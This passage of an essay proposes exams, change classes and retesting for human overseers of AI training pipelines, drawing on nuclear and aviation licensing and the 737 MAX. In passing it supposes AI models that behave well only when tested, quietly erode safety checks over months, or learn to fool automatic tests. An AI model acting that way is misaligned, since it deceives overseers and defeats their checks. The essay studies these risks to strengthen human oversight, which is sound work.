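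A high score would still exaggerate how well the person does at work, because candidates stay alert when a third of the changes in the test are faulty. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. The participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Airport security services deal with this by occasionally adding a fake weapon to the image of a real bag. An AI company could add a harmless fault to an overseer's ordinary work, as long as the system automatically removed it before it reached a real model.

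### Failures that nobody can yet stage

One example is a model that learned during ordinary training to behave well only when it recognises a test. Marks and colleagues could check their teams' answers because they had planted the hidden objective themselves. An objective that developed on its own might show different signs.

Some faults may appear only in a model larger than any that exists, or when thousands of machines work together. A small copy of the pipeline would not produce them, and a replay can contain only what has already happened. Examiners could invent warning signs for these faults, but they would be guessing, so candidates might learn to look for the wrong things.

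Slow failures are hard to simulate for another reason. Over several months, AI agents might make hundreds of small changes that each look sensible but together leave a safety check useless. An examiner could compress those months into an afternoon, but the candidate would then see the changes side by side and could notice the pattern much more easily than at work.

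## Licensing people for one system, and what happens when it changes

Reactor operators and airline pilots take their final examinations on one plant or one type of aircraft, which limits what they may operate. Regulators must decide how much of that qualification still applies when the person moves to another system or the system changes.

### What carries over between reactors

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a reactor operator's licence covers only the plant it names and the controls it specifies. It expires when the operator stops working for the company that runs the plant. The physics is the same at other plants, but the pumps, control-room layout and emergency procedures may differ.

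The NRC can waive the examinations for an operator who moves to a comparable plant, meaning one with a reactor from the same manufacturer running at about the same power. It has accepted 520 hours (13 full-time weeks) of work as a licensed operator in the previous two years as enough experience. The old employer can vouch for the operator's record, and the new one can confirm that the operator has learned its procedures.

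A similar waiver is possible when a company completes a second, comparable reactor beside its first. The evidence for it can include a written examination and practical tasks that cover only the differences. But except for supervisors who only handle fuel, nobody may hold licences at once for two reactors that aren't comparable. Under pressure, someone who did might follow the steps meant for the other reactor.

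Federal rules require reactor operators to know about changes to their plant's design, procedures and licence. The rules don't grade those changes by size, although aviation regulators grade changes to aircraft that way.

### How the FAA grades a change

In the United States, a pilot needs a type rating to command any jet or any aircraft weighing more than 12,500 pounds at take-off. An airline pilot who adds a type must pass a practical test on it, but normally doesn't repeat the written test, because weather, navigation and air law are the same in every aircraft.

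One type can include many models. Every version of the Boeing 737 since 1967 has shared a single type rating, so the FAA has repeatedly had to decide what a pilot of one version must learn before flying the next.

The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) explains the process. The manufacturer chooses an existing aircraft for comparison, lists the differences and proposes training for each. A board of FAA staff evaluates the proposal and decides. A difference needs no training if it doesn't affect safety or what pilots must know and do. Otherwise the board assigns it one of five levels.

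| Level | Training | Check afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read a bulletin or a new manual page | None at the time | A radio panel has moved |
| B | Lecture, slides or computer course | Test on the task or system | A new autopilot warning |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces the system | Check on a similar device | A different flight management computer |
| D | Practice manoeuvres in real time on a realistic device | Check on the affected manoeuvres | A speed brake with new settings |
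| E | Full flight simulator or the aircraft | Usually a full proficiency check | Major differences in handling |

Only Level E can lead to a separate type rating. The highest level given to any single difference sets the minimum level for the whole aircraft, so one new system could require thousands of pilots to train in a simulator.

The board can approve some changes by reviewing documents, such as converting a passenger aircraft to carry freight. For larger changes, it runs tests with pilots. In one test, pilots who know only the old aircraft fly the new one without any training. If they can't manage the chosen manoeuvres, the board assigns the new aircraft Level E and its own rating. If they can, the next test evaluates the proposed training course. Pilots take the course, pass a check and then make realistic flights with ordinary weather, air traffic control and equipment faults.

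### The Boeing 737 MAX

An earlier version of this process failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017 with larger engines than previous 737s. The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need no more than Level B training to fly the MAX. In 2011 it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots couldn't fly the old and new versions interchangeably. In July 2014 it announced that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator course. The FAA did not choose Level B, even provisionally, until August 2016. The computer course it approved took about two hours.

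The new engines sat higher and further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, CBS News reported, and did not give the FAA the test result.

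In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, they noted that if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to call it MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf agreed. MCAS had appeared in only two lines of a 482-slide briefing for the FAA the year before, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

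On 30 March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at lower speeds. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training materials. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the FAA's flight-test staff knew MCAS had become more powerful, but the staff who approved the level of pilot training told investigators that they had not known.

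On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A replacement sensor was wrong by 21 degrees, and MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to keep the nose up. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the motor that moves the tail, and they landed safely. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 on board. Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide.

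Boeing told the committee that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly described it by name to the FAA and airlines as a new feature. Its chief executive at the time said the manuals were meant to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft rather than teach them system details. The US transport department's watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limits in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Enforcing the existing rules would therefore not have been enough.

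Better training might not have prevented the crashes. The more basic fault was a design that let one bad sensor push the nose down repeatedly, which Boeing has since changed. A simulator course would also have been little help in an MCAS failure if it had left out MCAS, as the manuals did. But the second crash came four months after Boeing had sent airlines a written explanation of MCAS, which suggests that a Level A notice wasn't enough.

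In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. The FAA lifted its ban that November and required the training, including practice with a faulty angle sensor and with a tail motor that would not stop. In its current guidance, the FAA asks manufacturers for any data behind a claim that a design feature has no effect on pilots. It also tells evaluators to consider together all the changes made over a design's lifetime, since many small changes can produce a very different aircraft.

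### Freezing the procedures

Nuclear plants revise their procedures often, so a candidate might learn one version and be examined on another. To prevent this, a plant may choose to "freeze" its procedures for training and examination at a version and date agreed with the NRC. The control room continues to use the latest version, so the examination matches the course but can cover procedures that the plant has since revised.

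The exam uses a frozen version of the plant's procedures, but candidates see the current ones during their control-room shifts. Some have failed the written paper partly because they answered from the wrong version. The NRC therefore prefers a late freeze, and plants must tell candidates the date. If procedures change between the freeze and the licence, the NRC expects the plant to train people on the changes. One plant examined its candidates on new emergency procedures that it hadn't yet adopted, and the NRC held back their licences until it had.

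An AI company could save a copy of its pipeline's code, settings and data records for each examination, since it couldn't stop changing the pipeline itself for weeks beforehand. Examiners would set their questions from this copy and run the simulator on it. They would also record which files each answer depends on. If someone changed one of those files before the licence took effect, the candidate would have to answer a short extra question about the change.

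After that, the overseer's knowledge would gradually go out of date. Suppose the job depends on 200 facts about the pipeline, and a random 1 per cent of them change each week. Each week's two changes would seem unimportant, but after 26 weeks about 46 facts would have changed, leaving about 77 per cent (0.99²⁶) as the overseer learned them.

### A draft rule for AI overseers

The rule below is an illustration that no regulator has adopted. It covers changes to the pipeline, and periodic retesting would deal with skills that fade while the pipeline stays the same.

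A rating would name a model family, a training stack (the software and machines used to train the models) and a stage of work. An overseer might be rated to approve changes to the training recipe for one family of language models on the company's current stack. To make release decisions for the same models, that person would need to pass an examination on release but could skip the questions about the model family. An overseer who moved to another company would carry over their knowledge of statistics and evaluation design, but would need to be examined on the new employer's code, data and arrangements for stopping a run.

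The class of a change would depend on what the overseer has to know or do differently, not on how much code changed. Tidying ten thousand lines may make no difference to the overseer, while changing one line in the scoring program could let broken runs get the best scores.

| Class | When it applies | What the overseer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | Nothing on the overseer's task list changes | Nothing, but the team records its reasons |
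| Briefing | Some facts change, but the usual checks still work | Read a short note and answer questions about it |
| Partial test | There is a new kind of error to catch or a new check to learn | Take a short course, then find planted errors unaided |
| New rating | Most of the checks change, or overseers still miss serious errors after the course | Take the full examination on the new system |

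Overseers could not approve work affected by a change until they had completed the required step. The team making the change would propose its class and give evidence for it. A company office independent of the research managers could decide cases in the first two classes, while the outside body that runs the examinations would decide on partial tests and new ratings. Any overseer could ask that body to consider putting a change in a higher class. Every three months, the body would also compare the pipeline with the version on which each overseer was last examined, to catch small changes that had added up.

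When the right class isn't obvious, a trial like the FAA's could determine it. A few licensed overseers would read a briefing and then look for planted faults. If they did as well as before, the briefing would be enough. If not, they would take a short course and try again with different faults. If they succeeded this time, all overseers would have to take a partial test. Otherwise, they would all need a new rating.

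### Trying the rule on three changes

When a team adds a new data source, such as a collection of textbooks, and puts it through its existing filters, overseers need only a briefing, because they already know how to trace a source and search it for test questions. If another AI model wrote the new text, they need at least a partial test, because that model can pass on traits that an overseer who relied on filters for bad words or topics would miss. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues had a model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers, then trained a second copy of the same original model on them. The second model developed a preference for owls too, although the lists contained only numbers.

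*A new training method.* Until now, people have rated the model's answers to programming problems. Under the new method, a program runs the model's code and rewards it for passing automatic tests. The model might learn to fool the tests without solving the problems, so a rising score could be a sign of trouble. Imagine a trial with eight overseers, all of whom could find at least 16 of 20 planted faults under the old method. After a briefing, only two reach 16, but after a two-day course, seven do. A partial test should therefore be enough, though with only eight people a closer result would need repeating.

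*A new AI model that takes over most of the coding* is the easiest case to misclassify. The training stack may be the same on paper, so the team could describe the model as an upgraded tool. But if people wrote most of the code before, the overseer's job has changed from reviewing the work of colleagues, who can explain their choices, to checking much more work with unfamiliar mistakes. Anyone who approves code should need a new rating.

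At the leading companies, AI already writes most of the code, so a new model usually replaces another model. A partial test on the new model's typical mistakes would then be more proportionate, but nobody knows those mistakes on the first day. The company could have two overseers check each of the new model's important changes for the first few weeks, and use the faults they find to write the test. If it replaced its coding model every two months, each overseer would face about six partial tests a year, a heavy burden that companies would be tempted to avoid.

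### The incentive to call every change minor

A company would lose time whenever a change required a test, and requiring a new rating could delay a training run until enough overseers had passed. Each team would therefore have a reason to describe its work as an addition to something the overseers already knew, as Boeing's employees did with MCAS. The team might believe this description, because a system seems familiar to the people who build it.

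Random checks would make this harder. Suppose the outside body reviewed 60 changes, picked at random from those the company had put in the lowest two classes. If 5 per cent of all such changes belonged in a higher class, the reviewers would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). A company with repeated errors could lose the right to classify its own changes. The reviewers would need access to the code and test results, because a summary could mislead them too.

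The MAX case suggests two more precautions. If a change grows after it is first classified, the team should have to resubmit it, and the updated description should go directly to the people who decide on training. The company should have no influence over the trials. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee reported that even after the crashes, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure.

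The rule could also discourage safety improvements. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing left a backup method of calculating airspeed out of the MAX partly because it might have required simulator training. An AI company might likewise put off a better monitoring tool because its overseers would have to pass a test before using it. To avoid this, the rule could let the company run the new tool alongside the old one immediately, as long as no overseer relied on the new tool alone before passing.

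Outside examiners would have the opposite bias. The public would blame them for a dangerous change they had called minor, but probably not for a hundred unnecessary tests. If they classed every change as major, overseers would spend their time on unnecessary tests and might stop taking them seriously. The outside body should therefore publish how often overseers fail each kind of partial test before they take the course. If nearly everyone passes without the course, similar changes need only a briefing.

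## Retesting, practice requirements and loss of skill

People forget things even when the system they work on stays the same. A reactor operator may go a whole career without a serious leak, and most airline pilots never have an engine fail outside the simulator. Both licences therefore require regular retests and a minimum amount of recent work at the controls.

### The reactor operator's cycle

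The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses* requires each plant to give its operators a requalification programme lasting no more than 24 months, and to start the next one promptly afterwards. Operators must pass a comprehensive written examination in each programme and an operating test every year. The plant usually sets and marks these tests. The NRC approves the programme, can ask for copies of the tests and can give its own.

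The rule lists events that operators should practise at the plant or on a simulator. They practise start-ups, shutdowns, coolant leaks and losses of electrical power every year, and rarer problems, such as control rods that won't move, every two years. Plants can replace this list with one based on their own job analysis.

An operator must also work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each quarter. Someone who falls short must work 40 hours under a licensed colleague, including a full tour of the plant and the usual shift handovers, before resuming the job. Operators have a medical examination every two years, and the licence expires after six years. For renewal, the plant must certify that the operator has passed the retests and worked safely, and the NRC considers any violations on the operator's record. Operators don't have to retake the original examination.

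If an operator fails a retest, the NRC can require evidence of further training before that person returns to duty. Each plant must also offer a faster course for anyone whose results show a clear need.

### The airline pilot's cycle

Airline captains face tests more often. The Federal Aviation Administration's *§ 121.441 Proficiency checks* requires a captain to have passed a proficiency check on the same type of aircraft within the past 12 months. The check is a series of set manoeuvres, usually in a simulator. The captain must also have passed another check or completed an approved simulator course within the past six months. First officers need some simulator training or a check every year. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.440 Line checks* (2024) adds a yearly line check for captains, in which a check pilot watches them do their ordinary job.

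A pilot who fails a manoeuvre in a proficiency check can get extra training on the spot and try again. If the pilot still fails, the airline can't use them until they pass a check.

Pilots also need recent practice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires them to have made three take-offs and three landings in the same type of aircraft, or in a suitable simulator, within the past 90 days. Those who haven't must make three of each, supervised by a check pilot. One take-off must include a simulated engine failure, and one landing must follow an instrument approach to the lowest limits the airline may use.

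Some full-time pilots don't make enough landings to meet recency requirements. Long flights carry relief pilots, who take over while their colleagues rest and so seldom land the plane. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes simulator landings as a routine chore for them. AI overseers could also get too little practice if agents did most of the work and the overseers only approved it.

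Many large American airlines use an alternative system that tests for faded skills. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart Y—Advanced Qualification Program* requires a "First Look", in which pilots attempt selected tasks at the start of a training session, before any briefing or practice. The results therefore show what pilots have retained since the last session rather than what they have just relearned. The airline can put a struggling pilot on a schedule of extra training and checks. It can also replace the yearly line check with surprise checks, as long as every captain gets at least one every two years.

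The training cycle in this programme initially lasts up to 24 months. An airline that wants to retest less often must give the FAA evidence that a longer cycle is justified, and the FAA can then extend it to 36 months.

### What pilots forget when computers do the flying

Different skills fade at different speeds. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly by instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of their position.

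Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation leaves them with less practice at some parts of the job. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. The researchers turned off various automatic systems and counted significant mistakes. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

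The pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well. On arrival at the airport, with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer turned off, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 7 of 48 occasions, compared with 4 of 48 with the autopilot on. The difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they practised flying with both turned off at least sometimes.

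The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Nearly all could operate the older radio equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what came next. Three descended below the minimum height for the approach, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant mistake.

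The researchers also secretly disabled the automatic warnings and then made instruments fail. When an altimeter (the height gauge) went wrong, all 16 pilots said that something was odd, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned height. An AI overseer could likewise remark that a graph looks strange and then approve the run anyway.

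Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This may mean that pilots keep their skills by following what the computer is doing, though some of the pilots may have been less attentive people in general.

The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and nobody had tested its 16 pilots years earlier, so it can't show how much skill they had lost or prove that automation was the cause. It also appears never to have been directly replicated. But its results match those of the 1971 experiment, and they are worrying for AI overseers, who hardly need hand-eye skills and depend almost entirely on noticing and diagnosing problems.

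Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their regular training, but they handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airline training may cover only a few familiar failures, so retests need to include unfamiliar ones as much as the first examination does.

### Learning to program with an AI assistant

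Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran the closest experiment on programmers, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 software developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. Each developer had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write both programs. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

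According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the developers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an overseer needs most. The developers without AI ran into more errors while programming and had to fix them alone, and they probably learned from doing so. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

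Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How the developer used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
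| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The two developers at the top of the table relied on the AI for their code almost as much as the four who had it write everything, but they then asked questions about that code. The groups were small and the developers chose their own approach, so we can't tell whether the questions caused the higher scores. More curious people may both ask more questions and learn more.

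AI doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test taken without AI, and they still had an advantage a week later. But in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it, and people asked for help more often when it was cheaper. AI may be good at explaining facts but bad for learning to solve problems if it solves them for you.

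None of these experiments followed experienced engineers over several months to see whether they lost skills. Ordinary work records wouldn't show such a loss either, because two programmers can produce the same work with AI while differing greatly in skill, as Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of 10,419 users of a competitive programming website. Supervised contests that ban AI appeared to tell such programmers apart. Those who used AI to support their practice qualified, and those who used it to replace practice did not. An AI company would need unaided tests to find out whether its overseers were losing their skills.

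### How long should a pass remain valid?

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that anyone responsible for overseeing AI must keep a minimum level of understanding. They divide it into three abilities: checking the AI's output, reconstructing the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognising when to stop and call for help. Strength in one can't make up for weakness in another, so a test based on their proposal would need a separate pass mark for each. They recommend short periodic checks without AI, such as diagnosing a bug that an examiner has planted.

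Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the minimum. This is plausible, because a person who understands too little may manage well until the first unusual fault. But they ran no experiment and don't say where the minimum lies, so we can't use their claim to decide how often to retest people.

We can roughly estimate how often to retest by reversing the earlier example of a pipeline whose facts change each week. If a fraction *r* of what the examination tested goes out of date each month, and the overseer learns none of the changes, the share that still holds after *t* months is (1 − r)ᵗ. The longest interval that keeps this share at or above 80 per cent, the reactor pass mark, is ln 0.8 ÷ ln(1 − r) months.

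| Goes out of date each month | 80% still holds until | Still holds after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22 months | 79% |
| 5% | 4.4 months | 29% |
| 10% | 2.1 months | 8% |

The reactor industry's 24-month interval would therefore suit a pipeline that changed by about 1 per cent a month. At 5 per cent, an overseer would need a retest about every four months, and at 10 per cent, about every two months. These intervals assume the overseer knew everything on the day of the examination. Someone who knew only 90 per cent would fall below 80 per cent after a little over two months at the 5 per cent rate.

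However, overseers learn about many changes through their work, and major changes would trigger separate tests. If overseers learned about half the changes this way, the effective rate would fall from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, and the interval would lengthen to almost nine months. Nobody has published the real rate. A company could estimate it by taking an examination from three months ago and counting how many of the official answers are now wrong.

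Full examinations every few months would be tiring and expensive, so short, frequent tests may be better. An overseer might answer ten questions every two weeks. But luck would matter even more in a single quiz than in the full written paper. If the pass mark were eight out of ten, an overseer who knew 90 per cent of the material would fail about 7 per cent of quizzes, with about an 83 per cent chance of failing at least one of the 24 in a working year.

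The licensing body could instead add up the last eight quizzes, which cover about four months, and require 64 right answers out of 80. The overseer who knows 90 per cent of the answers would then fail about 0.2 per cent of the time, and one who knows 70 per cent would pass about 3 per cent of the time. A falling total would also give warning before an overseer failed.

The quizzes would have to be supervised or recorded. In the first trial run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25 per cent still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens and confirm that nobody was cheating.

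Giving overseers short notice of a retest would discourage cramming. In the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, auditors meet with a team so soon after the announcement that the team can't fill gaps in its understanding. The auditors also ask people to say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work. Examiners could similarly ask overseers to say when an answer about a change they approved relies on something they learned after approving it.

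Quizzes can't test whether someone acts in time, so overseers would still need a practical test every year. It could begin like the airlines' First Look, with planted faults before any briefing. An overseer who missed a minor fault could get coaching and try a similar one the same day. Someone who missed a critical fault should stop approving work until they had trained further and passed a new test.

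If many overseers failed, the job itself might be the problem. Lin and colleagues recommend giving people more time to practise, reducing how much the AI does, adding a second reviewer or moving the responsibility to people who can handle it. Otherwise a company could keep blaming individuals for failing to understand more work than anyone could.

### Practice when AI does the daily work

An overseer who spends the day reading AI summaries and approving changes gets little practice at finding faults without help. A recent-practice rule would therefore have to count particular tasks rather than hours worked. It might require an overseer to review at least ten real changes every 90 days without AI. The overseer would write down any problems before seeing the AI reviewer's report, then compare the two. Anyone who did not meet this requirement would do the next few reviews alongside another licensed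 overseer.

Overseers should do some technical work themselves as well as review code, since people seem to learn a lot from getting stuck and working their way out. They might find out why a small training run failed, for example, but they wouldn't need to write whole programs by hand. Lin and colleagues say that a software developer has to know what must always be true in the code and how it can fail, but doesn't have to remember a language's exact syntax.

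The following timetable is an illustration, based on 48 working weeks of 40 hours.

| Activity | How often | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz without AI | 20 minutes every two weeks | 8 |
| Unaided review of a real change | 2 hours a week | 96 |
| Hands-on technical work without AI | 1 day a month | 96 |
| Planted faults and simulator scenarios | 2 days a year | 16 |

This adds up to 216 hours, or 11 per cent of the overseer's working time, not counting any tests required after changes to the pipeline. That is a lot of time, but many American reactor operators spend more, because their plants commonly give each crew a week of training every five or six weeks. The weekly reviews would also be of some use to the company, because they cover real changes and might find faults that its AI reviewer had missed.

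The other half of the technical work would be harder to justify to a busy manager, because an agent could do it faster. A company might cancel the monthly practice day before an important training run, and again before the next one. To prevent this, it could adapt the reactor rule on minimum shifts by logging each overseer's practice and barring anyone who fell below the minimum from approving changes until they had made up the missing work under supervision.

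## Whether passing the examinations predicts safe work

Every examination described so far rests on the assumption that people who do well in it will do well at work. There is little direct evidence for this among reactor operators or airline pilots, partly because such evidence is hard to collect.

### Covering the job and predicting performance

Regulators mostly check content validity, or how well an examination covers the job. In *Licensure Examinations*, CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, treats an examination as valid in this sense if it is based on a job analysis. Reviewers can check this by comparing the questions with the list of tasks in that analysis.

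Predictive validity is how well examination results predict later performance on the job. Researchers measure it by calculating the correlation between people's scores and later assessments of their work. A correlation of 0 means the scores are no guide to the work, and 1 means they are a perfect guide. At 0.3, someone in the top half of the scores has about a 60 per cent chance of being in the top half at work, assuming both follow a bell curve.

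Suppose two AI overseers correctly answer a question about how a scoring program treats broken runs. One then looks for broken runs every week, while the other never does. The question has content validity because the job requires that knowledge, but it does not predict which overseer will catch an error.

The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) emphasises that a study of this kind first needs a sound measure of good work. If supervisors give their highest ratings to people they like, a high correlation between examination scores and ratings might show only that the examination predicts who is likeable.

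In the NRC's *Status Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Operator Licensing and Requalification Training*, Leeds (2012) told the agency's commissioners that the licensing process "continues to reliably predict" whether someone will be a competent operator. He cited the job analysis behind the examination questions and a favourable review by three experts whom the industry had engaged, but he did not compare anyone's score with their later work.

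The NRC had paid for a comparison of this kind after Three Mile Island. Davis, Mazour and Zaret (1981), in *Analysis, Conclusions, and Recommendations Concerning Operator Licensing*, analysed operators' training, backgrounds and job performance, partly to determine whether the written examination predicted performance. They studied the old examination, which had a lower pass mark, so their results may not hold for today's. No published study appears to have repeated the analysis with the current examination.

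### Why prediction is hard to measure

People who fail never do the job, so nobody finds out how well they would have done. Researchers can only compare those who barely passed with those who passed easily, which makes the examination look less predictive than it is. Leeds reports that 62 per cent of people entering reactor operator training in 2011 got a licence. If scores alone had determined who got through, a correlation of 0.3 between scores and job performance among everyone who started would have shrunk to about 0.2 among those who finished.

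Serious accidents are also too rare to show whether examination scores predict them. Suppose that operators with high scores make one disastrous error in every 10,000 years of work, and those with low scores make two. A study would need about 470,000 years of work, split evenly between the two groups, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The NRC licensed 6,769 first-time applicants between 2007 and 2022, and each of them would have to work for about 70 years to reach that total.

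Broader measures of safety are of limited use here because they give nearly every plant the same grade. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, 90 of 95 American reactors were in the top performance category for 2025, and the other five were in the second.

Finally, the effect of better operators is hard to separate from other changes that happen at the same time. The NRC found that "precursors", events that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong, became rarer between 2013 and 2022. Senior operators' pass rates rose over the same period, but plants also lost their outside electricity supply less often, and those losses often begin with the weather or the grid. Plants were also adding backup equipment after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and several older reactors closed.

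### What the reactor records show

The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Performance Trends between Fiscal Years 2013 and 2022* puts the overall pass rate for reactor operators at around 90 per cent or better in recent years. Pass rates on the operating test are 98 to 100 per cent for reactor operators and 96 to 100 per cent for senior operators. At least 70 per cent of written examinations had no failures. Since 2007, 449 first-time applicants have failed, 345 on the written paper and 104 on the operating test.

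Inspection results also look good. In 2023, NRC inspectors linked six of their 466 findings at American plants to training. Adding the figures for 2018 to 2022 from the NRC's *Report on the Effectiveness of Training at Operating Power Reactors* (2023) gives 41 out of 2,378, or 1.7 per cent. All the training findings from 2018 to 2022 were of very low safety significance.

These figures are weaker evidence about operators than they seem. They cover every kind of plant worker, and inspectors use the training label when a plant has failed to provide training or pass on knowledge. Inspectors may record a well-trained operator's mistake under another heading.

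On 16 May 2022, a disturbance on the electricity grid cut one of the two power supplies to the system that shuts down reactor 2 at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The plant had prepared a marked-up procedure for restoring power in this situation, but the crew mistakenly used the ordinary version. One of its steps disconnected the other supply. The reactor shut down automatically and lost its normal means of removing heat, so the crew had to use emergency cooling systems.

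In the NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3* (2022), the inspectors attribute the event to operator error but file it under "resources", so the most serious operator error in this evidence is missing from the training figures. The follow-up report, the NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Unit 2* (2023), gives the root cause as breakdowns "at all levels of the operating crew". The inspectors also made the company revise its first analysis, which had concentrated on that day's crew and neglected the poor preparation beforehand. Researchers can't simply count an error with several causes like this against one person's examination score.

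Another example is the start-up event of December 2022, in which licensed operators exceeded the limit on how fast power may rise. The plant concluded that they had not monitored enough different instruments or decided in advance which readings were critical. The NRC linked the event to reactor theory, but it could not attribute any of the 19 training findings from 2021–2023 to weak knowledge of fundamentals.

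Neither event shows that the examination failed. Only people who have passed may operate a reactor, so every error at the controls is made by somebody who passed. To learn whether the examination predicts safe work, researchers would need to compare the scores of operators who made errors with the scores of those who did not, and the NRC has not published that comparison.

### Good preparation or an easy test?

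A pass rate above 90 per cent could mean that plants prepare their candidates well and remove the weak ones early, or that the test is too easy.

The figures for 2011 support the first explanation. About 91 per cent of reactor operator candidates passed, but only 62 per cent of those who entered training obtained a licence. If the two figures describe similar groups, about 68 of every 100 trainees reached the examination and six of those failed it. The other 32 had already left, some because they were struggling and others perhaps for unrelated reasons. Plants also set their own trial examination before the NRC's. Leeds reports that when unusually many candidates failed the NRC's examination, several industry investigations found that the trial had been easier.

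Some evidence supports the second explanation too. Plants wrote 389 of the 424 written examinations between 2013 and 2022, although the NRC had to approve them. So few people fail the operating test that it can't separate strong candidates from average ones, and the NRC's own audit found that some of the test's critical tasks were impossible to fail. The NRC says that more selective training and changes to its examination standards may have affected the results.

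Operators have complained that the written paper is too hard. The Professional Reactor Operator Society told the NRC that questions had become "an exercise in memorization of trivial items", and that candidates had to answer from memory although operators use written procedures at work. The NRC replied that average scores had stayed between 85 and 89 per cent for ten years, and that nobody had shown that many of the questions were trivial. Steady scores don't rule out a harder paper, because plants might have taught more as the paper got harder. A paper full of trivia could also be hard to pass and useless for predicting who will run a reactor safely.

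Early screening probably explains most of the pass rate on the written test, but it is much less clear why almost nobody fails the operating test. The NRC could investigate by giving both tests to trainees halfway through the course. If most of them passed, the tests would be too easy.

Even an examination that nobody fails might make work safer, because candidates study for it and plants don't put forward people who aren't ready. A study of scores would miss this benefit, because it would show whether the examination identifies better operators but not whether preparing for it improves them all.

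### Pilots who fail tests

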